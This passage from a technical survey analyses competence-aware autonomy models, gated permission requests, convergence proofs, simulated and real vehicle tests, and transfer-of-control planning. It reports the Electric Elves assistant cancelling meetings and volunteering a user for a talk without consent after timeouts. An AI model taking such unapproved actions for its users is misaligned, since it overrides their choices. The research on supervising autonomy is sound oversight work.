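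A system is level-optimal in a state if it performs its chosen action at its competence for that action, and level-optimal overall if it does so in every state. The definition covers only the level of autonomy, so the planner must still choose the right action. A car that always waits behind the truck can be level-optimal even when pulling out would get it home sooner.

Level-safety and level-optimality can conflict because competence is the level with the lowest cost, even if the supervisor would never allow it. In the truck example, unsupervised autonomy has the lowest cost. If the supervisor will never let the car pass a truck unsupervised, the car can't operate at its competence for that maneuver and remain level-safe.

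### Why gated exploration preserves level-safety

Basich and colleagues prove that a system stays level-safe if it starts level-safe and changes κ only through gated exploration. The proof considers the permissions one at a time.

At the start, κ contains only levels in κ_H, by assumption. Suppose this is still true after some number of requests, and the system now asks for a new level l in state s for action a. If the supervisor says no, κ doesn't change. If the supervisor says yes, then the probability of a yes was above zero, so l belongs to κ_H(s, a) by definition. Adding l to κ(s, a) therefore leaves it a subset of κ_H(s, a). The same argument applies to every later request, so the system is always level-safe. ∎

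The proof holds even if the system's estimates are wrong, because a car with a badly wrong λ may request unsuitable levels but can't use them without permission. However, the proof relies on the initial κ. If a manufacturer permits unsupervised highway driving that the car's owner would never have allowed, the car isn't level-safe on delivery, and gated exploration won't fix this.

### Mistaken and outdated permissions

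Level-safety depends on what the supervisor would allow, and the supervisor may allow something unsafe. Basich and colleagues describe κ_H as the supervisor's belief about the system's competence. An overconfident passenger might let the car drive unsupervised on an icy road, and if it crashed, it would still have been level-safe throughout.

The definition is also weaker than it looks, because it includes any level with a nonzero chance of permission. Suppose a supervisor wants to refuse unsupervised passing but mistakenly approves 1% of requests. Unsupervised passing is then in κ_H, and the car remains level-safe after getting permission for it. The car can ask again after each refusal, so the chance of at least one mistaken approval is about 50% after 69 independent requests and 63% after 100, and it approaches 100% as the requests continue.

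If every request has some chance of a mistaken yes, κ_H contains every level and every possible κ is level-safe, so the theorem is still true but rules nothing out. A designer could strengthen it by including in κ_H only levels that the supervisor would permit most of the time, and by requiring several separate approvals before adding a level. With a 1% error rate, three independent mistakes in a row have a probability of one in a million. Real mistakes are less independent, since someone tapping "yes" to dismiss a message may do so three times.

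The published rule has no step for removing a level of autonomy. A permission the supervisor gave in July would still apply in January unless the state includes the season or weather. Overrides may count against a level enough that the planner stops using it, but this doesn't help much with unsupervised autonomy, because nobody has to be watching to override the system.

The patent application lets the system ask to lower the highest level it may use, which Basich and colleagues propose as a way to collect more data at a lower level. The system must still ask the supervisor, so demotion isn't automatic. Removing levels wouldn't weaken the proof of level-safety, because taking a level out of a subset leaves a subset. A supervisor could therefore be allowed to revoke any permission at any time, as long as the car still has a way to finish or stop safely.

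In the 2022 simulations, no person answered the requests. When the draw picked the highest level, the program added it if the likelihood of an override was below 15% in the navigation task or 5% in the obstacle-passing task. The simulations therefore tested whether the system could find lower-cost levels, not how well supervisors decide what to permit.

### The convergence theorem

The second main result is that, under certain conditions, the system converges to level-optimality as the number of responses grows without limit. The theorem by Basich and colleagues requires all of the following:

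- There is one supervisor, whose response probabilities never change and depend only on the current state and action, including the levels. Each response is an independent draw from those probabilities.
- The set of levels the supervisor would allow is also fixed, and the initial κ is level-safe.
- No state-action pair is "starved", meaning that the system keeps receiving responses for each one without end.
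- For every state and action, a path of adjacent levels leads from the initial κ to the competence, and the supervisor would allow every level on that path.
- The system follows gated exploration until the expected value of one more response falls below a small threshold everywhere. After that, it always uses the permitted level with the lowest estimated cost.

By the law of large numbers, if the supervisor overrides 10% of attempts, the observed share gets closer to 10% as attempts accumulate. The typical error is about 3 percentage points after 100 attempts and 0.3 points after 10,000. Once the estimates are accurate, another response adds almost no information, so the system stops exploring. If it has permission by then to use the autonomy level that matches its competence, that level has the lowest estimated cost, and the system uses it.

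The condition about paths can fail in ordinary situations. Suppose a car is initially allowed only to hand over the wheel, and its supervisor would happily watch it drive but hates approving each maneuver. The car can request only the one adjacent level, verified autonomy, which the supervisor always refuses. It therefore never gets to request supervised autonomy and keeps incurring 11 per truck instead of 3.66. Including supervised autonomy in the initial κ would avoid this.

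The condition about starvation is harder to meet. A car may encounter snow, darkness and a parked truck together only a few times in its life. The planner makes this worse by choosing routes that avoid situations where the system is predicted to need help, so it collects the least data where its competence is most uncertain. The theorem also gives no rate of convergence, so experiments are needed to measure how quickly a system learns in practice.

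### Checking the proof

The proof requires the value of further feedback to fall to zero. Basich and colleagues measure this value with the expected value of sample information, which is the expected gain from seeing one more response before the system chooses a level of autonomy.

An intermediate line of the printed proof is wrong. If U is the value of a level, the proof reaches this expression once λ_H is known:

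Σ over σ of max over l of U(l) λ_H(σ | l) − max over l of U(l)

The next line moves the subtracted term inside the sum over signals σ and writes the result as the sum of max U(l)(1 − λ_H(σ | l)). The two expressions are not equal. With a single level of value 1 and two equally likely signals, the first is ½ + ½ − 1 = 0, but the second is ½ + ½ = 1. The proof then moves the sum inside the bracket, which gives 1 − 1 = 0 again.

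The definition of the value of information has a problem too, because it uses the same l for the level that produces the signal and the level chosen afterwards. If two levels each have a value of 1, and one always produces an approval while the other never produces a signal, the expression equals 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, even though there is nothing left to learn.

The conclusion still holds under the usual definition, in which a response arrives at some fixed level m and the system then chooses the best level for the future. If the system already knows λ_H, the response doesn't change its estimates, so the lowest expected cost is the same after every signal. The expected change in cost is:

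Σ over σ of λ_H(σ | m) × min over l of q(l) − min over l of q(l) = 0

This equals zero because the probabilities of the signals add up to 1. As the estimates approach λ_H, the value of another response approaches zero too, as long as the costs stay finite. A takeover level that always completes the task is enough to keep the optimal costs finite. ∎

The stopping rule causes a more serious difficulty, because the value of one response can be zero while the value of several is not. Suppose that a car knows the cost of supervised passing, 3.66, but has never passed a truck unsupervised. It begins by treating every override rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, so its average estimate is 1/2. Each unsupervised pass without an override lowers the estimate:

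| Unsupervised passes without an override | Estimated override rate | Expected cost of an unsupervised attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 6.37 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 4.82 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 4.05 |
| 3 | 1/5 | 3.59 |

Three clear passes would change the car's choice, but one would not, so at the start the value of one more response is zero. A car that followed the stopping rule literally would never try unsupervised passing. If the supervisor never overrode the car, its cost would be 3.66 per truck when it could have been 1.25.

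Permission raises a similar issue. The proof shows that the system has a nonzero probability of reaching its competence, but convergence requires a probability of 1. If the supervisor approves half of all requests and the car stops asking after three, it has a one in eight chance of never getting permission.

Both gaps would close if the car kept trying permitted levels and asking for new ones, less and less often but without ever stopping. Any level with a fixed chance of permission would then eventually enter κ, and the car would be guaranteed to find its best level. Unfortunately, κ would also come to include levels that the supervisor permits only by mistake, and with permanent permissions, those levels would stay in it.

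### Inconsistent and changing supervisors

Real supervisors make mistakes, and they can also appear inconsistent when they aren't. Basich and colleagues give the example of a robot that can push doors open but can't pull them open. Its supervisor correctly approves every push door and refuses every pull door, but the answers look random if the robot's state doesn't distinguish the two kinds.

They reply that the system still converges to its competence for the features it uses, although this competence may be low. If half the doors are push doors, the robot predicts a 50% chance of approval at every door. With the costs and success rate of the truck example, a 50% chance is low enough that handing over control has a lower expected cost than asking, so the robot would hand over control at doors it could open alone. It needs the missing feature before it can do better.

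A supervisor's responses may also change as they get to know the system. Basich and colleagues expect the responses to stabilize eventually, provided the system's abilities stay fixed, and they argue that early errors then stop mattering. They suggest speeding this up with a training period and standard criteria for when to approve or override.

Early errors in the feedback profile average out if the system keeps collecting responses. Suppose a nervous supervisor overrides 50 of the first 100 attempts and 2% of later ones. The overall share of overrides is 6.8% after 1,000 attempts and about 2.5% after 10,000. However, early errors in κ don't average out, because a single mistaken permission from the first week remains in force no matter how many correct answers follow it. A software update can also change the car's abilities, and the old responses then no longer reflect how the car drives.

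Responses can also become stable because the supervisor gets bored and stops watching, and that stability is enough for the theorem. An inattentive supervisor overrides less often, which lowers the override rate recorded in λ and the estimated cost of supervised autonomy. The car may then treat the lack of overrides as evidence that it would do well unsupervised.

Costen, Rigter and colleagues instead model the supervisor's condition explicitly. Basich's 2023 dissertation, *An Introspective Approach for Competence-Aware Autonomy*, presents a version of the competence-aware model with several changing supervisors. This version keeps the original's guarantees and can represent strictly more situations.

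### Partly observed states

The original theory assumes that the system can always identify its current state. A car behind a parked truck may only be able to estimate the probability that the oncoming lane is occupied, for example at 30%. In 2022, Basich and colleagues identified two obstacles to extending their model to such cases.

The first problem is deciding which state a response belongs to. Suppose the supervisor can see the oncoming lane but the car cannot. The lane is occupied 30% of the time, and the supervisor overrides 90% of attempts when it is occupied and 5% when it is clear. After an override, the probability that the lane was occupied rises to about 89%. The car could count about 0.89 of the override toward the occupied state and 0.11 toward the clear state, but this calculation uses the override rates that the car is trying to learn, so it would have to estimate the rates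 and the hidden states together.

The second obstacle is defining competence for a belief. Suppose the expected costs are as follows:

| Level | Lane clear | Lane occupied | 30% chance of occupied |
|---|---|---|---|
| No autonomy | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Supervised | 3 | 12 | 5.7 |
| Unsupervised | 1 | 100 | 30.7 |

Unsupervised autonomy is best if the lane is clear, and a takeover is best if it is occupied. But if the chance of an oncoming car is 30%, supervised autonomy has the lowest expected cost, although it is not the best level in either state. The car therefore can't compute its competence for a belief from its competence in each state alone.

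Basich and colleagues suggested defining competence by what the system observes instead of the state it is in. The dissertation later gave a well-defined extension of the model to partially observable settings. With this kind of extension, the supervisor still decides whether to give permission, and may know more than the car about the oncoming lane, or less if the truck also blocks their view.

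## Tests of competence-aware systems on simulated and real vehicles

The convergence theorem guarantees level-optimality only after an unlimited number of responses, so experiments are needed to show how quickly a competence-aware system learns. Most published experiments are simulations in which a program plays the supervisor. Their main measure is the share of states in which the system uses the level of autonomy that matches its competence, plotted against the number of signals (approvals, disapprovals and overrides) it has received.

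### The first simulations

Basich and colleagues published the model in 2020 and tested it on a simulated delivery robot and a simulated self-driving car. *Competence-Aware Systems for Long-Term Autonomy* (Basich, 2020) reports that after about 50 signals and 30 episodes, or runs, of the driving task, the system had become level-optimal in every state it could reach. Its expected cost fell from about 25 to about 10 over that period.

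### Driving around Amherst

In 2022, Basich and colleagues simulated a car that drives between places on a map of Amherst, Massachusetts. At an intersection, the car can wait, turn left or right, go straight or make a U-turn. Its state records whether pedestrians are present, whether something blocks the view, and how many other vehicles are there, from zero to four. The simulated supervisor follows fixed rules. For example, it overrides a right turn only when a pedestrian, a blocked view and another vehicle are all present, and it always objects when the car tries to pass an obstruction on a single-lane road.

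The supervisor's consistency is the share of the time it follows these rules. Otherwise, it picks one of the possible signals at random. Basich and colleagues tested consistencies of 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, and one that starts at 0.6 and rises by 0.1 after every route. With a consistency of 0.8, 20% of signals are random, and under supervision half of those are overrides, so the supervisor overrides 10% of the maneuvers it has no objection to.

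The car reached 100% level-optimality over all reachable states with each of the four supervisors, but it needed roughly twice as many signals at a consistency of 0.8 as at 0.9. One reason may be the rule that stands in for the supervisor's permission, which lets the car act unsupervised only if the estimated override rate is below 15%. If the car estimated that rate simply by counting overrides, then after 20 attempts at an acceptable maneuver, the observed rate would be 15% or more about 32% of the time at a consistency of 0.8, but only about 8% of the time at 0.9.

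With the improving supervisor, the car learned about as fast as with a consistency of 0.9 or 1.0. Basich and colleagues conclude that the system copes well with someone who understands it poorly at first. However, this supervisor gives random signals only on the first four routes. A person who takes months to learn what a car can do would be a much harder test.

On one fixed route, the competence-aware car's average cost fell within 40 signals and ended well below that of a comparison car, which ignored the supervisor when planning and always drove under supervision. Over 100 random routes, the comparison car received signals at a steady rate, while the competence-aware car needed fewer and fewer.

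The size of this advantage depends on costs that the researchers chose. Each turn has a base cost of 10, watching adds 1, and an override or a takeover adds 10. At an easy intersection, a supervisor with a consistency of 0.9 overrides 5% of turns by mistake, so a supervised turn costs 10 + 1 + 0.5 = 11.5 on average and an unsupervised one costs 10. At an intersection where the supervisor's rules call for an override, supervision costs 10 + 1 + 9.5 = 20.5 on average and an immediate takeover costs 20. If watching were free, supervision would cost 19.5 there and be the better choice.

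The car also saved by changing its routes. By the 100th episode, it tended to avoid downtown Amherst and the university, where pedestrians, blocked views and single-lane roads are common. The comparison car could neither hand over control in advance nor drive unsupervised, so the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of learning from the benefit of having more levels of autonomy. A car with a few handwritten rules, such as handing over control at every obstruction on a single-lane road, would have been a stronger comparison.

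Turns in this simulation always succeed, whoever drives, so an override at a crowded intersection doesn't prevent an accident. The results therefore measure how well the car predicts its supervisor, not safety.

The scoring has a similar limitation because Basich and colleagues wrote the supervisor's rules so that the correct level is always either no autonomy or unsupervised autonomy. Verified and supervised autonomy help collect responses but are never the correct final level, so the car only has to sort its maneuvers into two groups.

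The levels counted as correct also don't quite match the formal definition of competence as the level with the lowest expected cost. Even at the lowest success rate, getting past an obstruction unsupervised has an average cost of 5, compared with 11 for a takeover, so by this definition the car's competence would be unsupervised autonomy even on single-lane roads. The researchers count "no autonomy" as correct there because the supervisor objects to the maneuver, so the level-optimality scores measure agreement with the supervisor's rules.

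### Passing an obstacle

The second simulation in 2022 covers only the maneuver of passing a parked vehicle, but it does include crashes, which carry a very high penalty. At first the car could only hand over control or drive under supervision, and it needed just over 100 signals to become level-optimal in every state it could reach.

Basich and colleagues attribute the slower learning to a stricter rule for permission, which required an estimated override rate below 5%.

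The roughly 100 signals were all overrides. They don't include attempts that the supervisor allowed to continue, so the supervisor watched many more than 100 actions. For a single maneuver in a single state, it would take 59 attempts in a row without an override to establish with 95% confidence that the true override rate is below 5%. The simulated car needed fewer attempts because its feedback profile generalizes from one state to similar ones and it had only 50 states to learn about. A real street has far more states, and many of them are rare.

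The car's average cost came close to its best value before the car was level-optimal in every state, because states that seldom occur have little effect on an average. This result is encouraging for efficiency but less so for safety, since the car could crash in one of those rare states.

### When the state leaves something out

In the tests so far, the car's state includes everything the supervisor reacts to, but a real supervisor may react to something the designers left out of the state. The robot that can't tell push doors from pull doors has this problem, and more responses from its supervisor only make it more certain that its chance of approval is 50%.

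Cars can have the same problem. Someone may be happy to wait behind a parked truck but take the wheel when another driver pulls up behind them, because they feel they are holding people up. The vehicle behind doesn't affect whether the car can pass the truck safely, so an engineer has little reason to put it in the planning model.

Each new feature multiplies the number of states, which is a reason not to include everything the sensors can detect. The car in Amherst tracks six features that its planner doesn't use at first: whether there is a vehicle behind it, to its left or to its right, whether it has been waiting, whether it is day or night, and whether the weather is sunny, rainy or snowy. Adding all six would multiply the number of states by 2⁵ × 3 = 96.

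Iterative state space refinement adds only the features that help to predict the supervisor. Basich and colleagues published this version of the method in 2021:

1. The system finds states in which, for at least one action, it can't predict any response with high confidence.
2. It drops those in which the mixed responses could easily be due to chance, and picks one of the rest at random.
3. It sets aside a quarter of all recorded responses for testing.
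4. It searches the unused features for those most closely related to the responses in the chosen state, without picking several that carry the same information.
5. It trains a new feedback profile with each candidate and keeps the candidate that best predicts the responses it set aside.
6. If the improvement is large enough, it adds the feature to its state and plans again.

The second step matters because even a reliable supervisor sometimes makes mistakes. If a supervisor gives the right answer 95% of the time, two answers about the same kind of door will disagree 9.5% of the time. Ten answers would split evenly only about 0.006% of the time, so an even split is strong evidence that something is missing.

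A candidate can also be a set of features, because some features matter only in combination. For example, a supervisor might dislike rain only at night.

The published value of δ for the first step is a mistake. A state qualifies if no response has a predicted probability above 1 − δ, and Basich and colleagues give δ as 0.95 in both the 2020 and 2021 versions. No state could qualify under the resulting threshold of 0.05, because at least one of the four possible responses always has a probability of 0.25 or more. They probably meant a threshold of 0.95.

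Refinement changes the state, the feedback profile λ and the human transition function τ, but not the car's model of its own driving. Basich and colleagues justify this by assuming that the driving model is accurate wherever the car may act by itself, and that the supervisor stops any action the car can't perform. For example, the car can learn to hand over on ice if a supervisor always takes over there, even if it doesn't know how it would have driven. But if the supervisor doesn't know that ice is a problem, the method will find no inconsistency in the supervisor's responses.

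They also prove that the method eventually leaves no unpredictable states if the system has access to every feature the supervisor uses, the supervisor is consistent enough, and responses keep arriving for every state and action. They add that a new feature can never turn a predictable state into an unpredictable one, but this is true only because a state that the feature divides no longer exists. The states that replace it can be unpredictable. For example, if a supervisor approves 96 of 100 requests in a predictable state, a new feature could divide them into one state with 92 requests, all approved, and an unpredictable state with 8 requests and only 4 approvals.

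It also isn't obvious that a state's permissions should carry over when the state is divided. For example, permission to open closed doors unsupervised perhaps shouldn't extend to pull doors. Basich suggested moving all affected states back to a lower level of autonomy, so that the system has to collect new responses before it can regain the higher one.

### Refinement in simulation

Basich and colleagues tested the 2020 version of the method on a simulated campus with crosswalks and doors. The robot's state included the traffic at a crosswalk and whether a door was open. The supervisor also considered visibility at the crosswalk, the door's size, and whether it had to be pushed or pulled. They added misleading features to make the search harder. In one building, for example, each door's color corresponded exactly to its size.

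When deliveries were random, the robot found the missing features, ignored the misleading ones and reached nearly 100% level-optimality. When it repeated one fixed delivery, it never found the missing crosswalk feature, because its route included only one crosswalk and visibility there never changed. In the fixed task, a robot without refinement stayed below 40% level-optimality across visited states, more than 40 percentage points behind the robot with refinement.

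The 2021 simulation by Basich and colleagues ran for 200 random deliveries and added a fourth missing feature. The supervisor considered the number of pedestrians nearby, which the robot couldn't measure, but the robot learned to use the time of day as a substitute. It reached roughly 100% level-optimality over all states and more than 90% over the states it visited. The figure for all states rose only from about 93%, because most states contain no obstacle and the robot was allowed to act unsupervised in those from the start.

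In 2022, Basich and colleagues tested refinement with three kinds of simulated supervisor. These follow the ordinary rules and also take control in the following cases:

| Supervisor | In Amherst | When passing an obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | Always on snowy nights; when passing an obstruction in snow, or on a two-lane road on a rainy night; at intersections on rainy nights | In snow or on rainy nights |
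| Conscientious | When a vehicle is behind the car and the car passes an obstruction, waits at an intersection or meets another vehicle there | When a vehicle is behind the car and the car stops, or edges out after being stuck |
| Rushed | Not tested | When the car is stuck or stops, or has priority but doesn't go |

Bad weather does not affect the simulated car's driving, so the car's skill stays the same when the cautious supervisor lowers its competence. The rushed supervisor's impatience also lowers the car's competence without changing its skill.

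In Amherst, the car with refinement became level-optimal in every state it visited, needed far fewer signals than the car without refinement, and added only features that its supervisor used. In the obstacle-passing task, it became level-optimal in all or nearly all visited states with fewer than 50 signals for each of the three supervisors.

The car without refinement sometimes stopped receiving signals. Because it couldn't predict when its supervisor would object, it had learned to hand over control in a large part of the state space, including conditions in which the supervisor would have let it drive. The model records no signal when the supervisor drives from the start, so a drop in signals can mean either that the car no longer needs help or that it has stopped driving itself. The same is true in the other experiments, so the total cost, which includes 10 for every takeover, is a better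 measure of the supervisor's burden.

### A robot among push doors and pull doors

In 2021, Basich and colleagues also tried refinement on a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot. The robot had to get from one corner of a test area to another and could choose which doors to go through. The supervisor let it open push doors but not pull doors, and the robot's state initially didn't include which type a door was.

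At first, the robot took the shortest route, which led to a pull door, and needed help. After it added the door type to its state, it avoided that door and went through a push door. But it then tried a different pull door, because it wasn't yet confident that the supervisor had refused because of the door's type rather than something specific to the first door. The supervisor refused again and had to help. The robot's final route used only push doors, although it was longer than the other two.

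The experiment shows the method working on a physical robot with real movement and sensing. But it covered only one robot on one journey, and the robot could already detect the feature that mattered.

### Two safety drivers

The evidence closest to ordinary driving comes from a self-driving car prototype. Basich reported in 2020 that an initial version of the competence-aware system had run on a working prototype, but gave no results. In 2022, Basich and colleagues published an analysis of overrides by two safety drivers, who sit in a test car to take control if necessary. The car could drive under supervision or hand over control completely. Drivers overrode the car by braking or accelerating while it was driving.

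The analysis gives the correlation between each of three override signals and each of eleven features in the car's model, separately for each driver. A correlation of 1 or −1 would mean that a feature predicts the signal perfectly, and 0 that the two have no linear relationship. The features have numbers instead of names. These are some of the values:

| Feature and override signal | Driver 1 | Driver 2 |
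|---|---|---|
| Feature 4, first signal | 0.375 | 0.384 |
| Feature 5, first signal | −0.379 | −0.372 |
| Feature 1, second signal | −0.146 | 0.255 |
| Feature 11, second signal | −0.059 | 0.295 |
| Feature 1, third signal | −0.055 | −0.410 |
| Feature 11, third signal | −0.168 | −0.549 |

Basich and colleagues write that no feature has a correlation beyond ±0.4, but the printed values for the second driver include −0.410 and −0.549. That driver's values for features 7 and 8 are also identical to three decimal places for all three signals. This may be a copying error, or the two features may have always coincided on that driver's trips.

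The larger correlations weaken the argument only a little. A correlation of −0.549 accounts for about 30% of the variation in a signal, so even the strongest feature leaves most of it unexplained. The bigger problem is that weak individual correlations can occur even when no important features are missing, although they are also what one would expect if some were. Suppose a driver overrides exactly when it is raining, it is dark and there is a car behind, and each of these is true half the time, independently of the others. The three features together predict every override, but each one alone has a correlation of only 0.38 with overrides.

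Another possible explanation is that a driver may brake because of what they expect the car to do in a few seconds, which leads the model to link the override to the wrong state and action. Basich's dissertation, *An Introspective Approach for Competence-Aware Autonomy*, extends the learning model to this kind of feedback.

The data provide somewhat better support for the claim that drivers differ. The two drivers are almost identical on features 4 and 5 for the first signal, but for the second signal, features 1 and 11 have correlations of opposite sign. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of observations, which the analysis omits. The gap of 0.35 for feature 11 could easily be due to chance with 30 observations per driver, but almost certainly not with 300.

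If drivers differ this much, a manufacturer can't simply combine the responses from a fleet of cars, because the combined profile might not describe any individual driver. Basich suggested standard criteria or a training period for supervisors for this problem too.

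## Models of handing control to a person and back

Basich and colleagues treat a handover as instant, but a real supervisor may be asleep or on the phone, and even an alert one needs time to take over. *Building Strong Semi-Autonomous Systems* (Zilberstein, 2015) cites research showing that drivers who don't look across a curve 5 to 8 seconds before they reach it fail to slow down enough. At 30 miles an hour, a car covers 220 to 350 feet in that time.

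An agent can plan what to do if nobody answers, estimate in advance whether a handover will work, or switch control less often because each switch carries a penalty. Researchers have built all three into Markov decision processes. An early example is a group of software office assistants from 2000.

### Electric Elves: asking, waiting and deciding anyway

Electric Elves ran at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute. Each researcher in one group had a software assistant, called Friday, that could delay meetings, volunteer its user for a presentation and order lunch. Friday often lacked information about where its user was or what they wanted, but it couldn't keep interrupting them to get it.

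Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, describe a first version that learned from each user's past answers. One decision tree predicted what the user would do, and another predicted whether the user would want to make the decision personally. If so, Friday asked and then waited indefinitely, while colleagues sat in the meeting room with no news. The researchers then added a limit of five minutes, after which Friday made the decision itself. In daily use, Friday still made some dramatic mistakes:

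- It canceled a meeting with the division director after generalizing too far from a few examples.
- It canceled the group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out.
- It delayed one meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- It volunteered Tambe for a presentation that he didn't want to give.

Scerri and colleagues proposed transfer-of-control strategies, which are sequences of steps planned in advance. They replace two simpler rules: waiting forever, which fails if the user never answers, and waiting for a fixed time, which fails if the agent's own choice can do serious damage. In their notation, H gives the decision to the user, A has the agent decide, and D changes the arrangements to allow more time, for example by delaying a meeting. H(5)A means asking the user, waiting up to five minutes, and then deciding. HDHA means asking, delaying the meeting, asking again,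 and then deciding.

The expected value of H(T)A depends on the quality of the user's decision (Q_H) and the agent's (Q_A), the speed of the user's answers, and the cost of waiting (W):

EU = ∫₀ᵀ P(t) [Q_H − W(t)] dt + P(no answer by T) × [Q_A − W(T)]

P(t) is the probability density of an answer at time t.

For example, suppose it is five minutes before a meeting and someone has to decide whether to tell colleagues that the user will attend. The user's decision is worth 10 and Friday's is worth 4. Waiting costs 1 per minute before the meeting starts and 5 per minute afterwards, because people are sitting in the room. A delay costs 0.5 and gives another 15 minutes at the lower waiting cost. Scerri and colleagues estimated that users took five minutes on average to answer a message on their office computer and an hour to answer one on a handheld device. If an answer is equally likely to come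 at any moment, the strategies have these expected values:

| Strategy | User at office computer | User with handheld device |
|---|---|---|
| Decide immediately (A) | 4 | 4 |
| Ask, then decide after 5 minutes (H(5)A) | 4.63 | −0.32 |
| Ask, delay, ask again, then decide (H(5)DH(15)A) | 4.80 | −11.77 |
| Ask and wait forever (H) | −2.36 | −271 |

Asking the user is worthwhile only if they are at their computer, and even then the agent, Friday, must be ready to take the decision back. Before the meeting starts, waiting another minute gives roughly a 0.2 chance of gaining 6. That is an expected gain of about 1.2, slightly more than the penalty of 1 for waiting. After the meeting starts, the penalty rises to 5 per minute.

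Scerri and colleagues prove a general version of this result. The agent should eventually take the decision back if, at some point, the expected loss from further waiting exceeds the advantage of the user's decision over its own. If the loss per minute and the chance of an answer never change, an agent that was right to ask should keep waiting. They also find that a delay helps most if the chance of an answer is moderate, because extra time makes little difference when the user almost never answers or would answer quickly anyway.

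### How Friday planned a sequence

Friday chose its strategy by solving an MDP. The state records who has the decision, whether they have answered, and the time. Friday can give the decision to someone, wait, or delay the meeting. If it gives the decision away or waits, the clock moves forward one step and an answer may arrive. A delay sets the clock back, which leaves more time before the deadline. The process ends when an answer arrives or the deadline is reached.

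The published transition probabilities contain a slip. For the chance of an answer during an interval, the table gives the share of all answers that arrive in that interval. This share should be divided by the probability that no answer has come before the interval, because the agent reaches the interval only in that case. If answers take five minutes on average, the chance of one in the next minute is always about 18%, but the printed formula gives about 7% for the sixth minute. An agent that followed the formula could stop waiting for the user's answer too early.

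The working version had 2,800 states for each meeting, with the user's location as one of the state variables. One of its policies was to ask the user, wait, and then delay the meeting by 15 minutes without permission. Scerri and colleagues also gave a fourth delay an infinite penalty, which by itself ruled out another series of 50 delays.

Users could add their own limits. Some users forbade Friday from moving meetings to lunchtime, and others required it to ask them in particular situations. These limits work much like the autonomy profile κ. If a user's limits rule out every action in some state, the planner also rules out any earlier action that could lead to that state.

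Ten people used Electric Elves heavily between June and December 2000, and the assistants monitored nearly 700 meetings. Most users had about half their meetings delayed or canceled, and Friday usually made at least half of those changes by itself. After the MDP replaced the decision trees, none of the four mistakes happened again. The remaining errors were typically small, such as asking the user a few minutes earlier than necessary.

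This is good evidence that planned handovers can work in daily use, although the users were the researchers' own group and the comparison with the decision trees comes from experience, not a controlled trial. Some users also adapted to Friday by arriving a minute or two early so that it wouldn't decide they were late and delay the meeting.

In separate tests, Scerri and colleagues varied the penalty for rescheduling and counted the states in which Friday would ask. There were most such states when the penalty was intermediate. If the penalty is low, Friday can risk a mistake, and if it is very high, Friday can confidently decide against rescheduling. Asking is most useful in between, where the right choice is less obvious.

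In simulations beyond this office, with randomly generated groups of 3 to 25 decision-makers, the best strategy transferred control more than once in 70% of cases. But if the costs and response times hardly vary, one fixed strategy can be enough. Friday also ran auctions to choose presenters for research meetings, and for that task the researchers could replace the MDP with three lines of code. The short program gave the human team leader time to decide, then chose a presenter itself. In tests on past auctions, it closed them within a few hours of when the MDP had.

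### A handover inside a route plan

A semi-autonomous car approaching a road it can't drive may have only seconds to get a response from its driver. *Hierarchical Approach to Transfer of Control in Semi-Autonomous Systems* (Wray, Pineda and Zilberstein, 2016) divides the problem of transferring control into two levels. A route planner decides where the car should hand over control, and a lower-level model decides how to get the driver's attention in the time available.

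Their car can drive itself only on some roads, such as well-mapped ones, while the human can drive on all of them. A state (s, i) contains the car's location s and the current driver i, who is either the human or the machine. An action (a, j) contains a direction a and the driver j who should have control next. The probability of reaching location s′ with driver k in control is:

- If the plan keeps the same driver (i = j): Tᵢ(s, a, s′) for k = i, and 0 for any other k
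- If the plan calls for a change (i ≠ j): Tᵢ(s, a, s′) × h(k)

Tᵢ describes how driver i moves through the road network, and h(k) is the probability that driver k has control after the attempted handover. The original driver stays in control during the attempt. A car that needs help on the next road must therefore start the handover on the current one.

The lower-level model is a partially observable MDP because the car can't directly observe whether the driver is paying attention. Its state includes the time remaining, the last message and the driver's condition. The car gets some information about the driver from noisy sensors, and it can send another message or abort.

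Suppose that an attentive driver responds to a chime 80% of the time and a distracted one 20% of the time, and that the car initially considers both equally likely. After an unanswered chime, the probability that the driver is attentive falls to:

(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.2

A more insistent message is now probably better than a second chime. The model also accounts for annoyance, which counts against starting every handover with the loudest warning. If the driver still doesn't respond, the car aborts the handover by pulling over.

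Wray and colleagues solve this lower-level model in advance and use its results to set h. The route planner can then treat each handover as a step with a known chance of success. For example, suppose one route takes 20 minutes and needs one handover, while another takes 26 minutes and needs none. If the handover fails, the car waits at the side of the road for 10 minutes until the driver is ready. If handovers succeed 90% of the time, the route with the handover takes 21 minutes on average, so the car should take it. If the driver is sleepy and the success rate is 30%, that route takes 27 minutes on average, so the car should take the other one. The two routes are equally good at a success rate of 40%.

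*Abstractions in Reasoning for Long-Term Autonomy*, a 2019 dissertation by Wray, extends route planning to drivers who prefer to do less driving. The planner first finds the shortest travel time, then allows a limited amount of extra time to get more autonomous driving. With a 5-minute limit, it could choose a 24-minute route with 20 minutes of autonomous driving over a 20-minute route with only 8.

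Requesting a supervisor's attention can also be a separate step from transferring control. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to Cooperative Control and Adjustable Autonomy*, Mouaddib, Zilberstein and colleagues describe a planner that determines when a robot should take each step. They intend it for robots exploring areas with parts too complex or risky to cross alone.

### What the safety guarantee covers

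Wray and colleagues call a state live if whoever has control can act there. If the machine still has control when the car enters a road the machine can't drive, the state isn't live, and the model treats it as a dead end from which the car can't reach its destination. A policy is strong if it guarantees that the system stays in live states, and weak otherwise. A system is strong if its optimal policy is strong.

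Zilberstein had proposed a similar distinction a year earlier, in which a strong system stays safe however long the human takes to help, provided that help eventually comes. For example, a Mars rover that stops, keeps its battery charged and waits for instructions can survive a slow reply from Earth. If it runs out of power and can't recharge, no later instruction will help. Whether a system is strong therefore depends on the assumptions made about its human operator, including how slow and error-prone the operator can be.

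In the full version of their paper, Wray and colleagues show that the combined car model provides the required guarantees if the car can always abort a handover safely. This assumption may be false in a tunnel or on a bridge with no shoulder. If the car failed to stop safely in even one of 10,000 aborted handovers, a policy that relied on handovers would no longer be strong, although the risk might still be acceptable.

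Wray and colleagues tested the planner on road data from 10 cities and found that sharing the driving had benefits. Road maps can be used to test whether the planner finds good routes, but they don't show how quickly a distracted driver responds to a chime. The lower-level model has to supply that estimate, so an error in the estimate affects both the route and the guarantee.

### Paying for every switch

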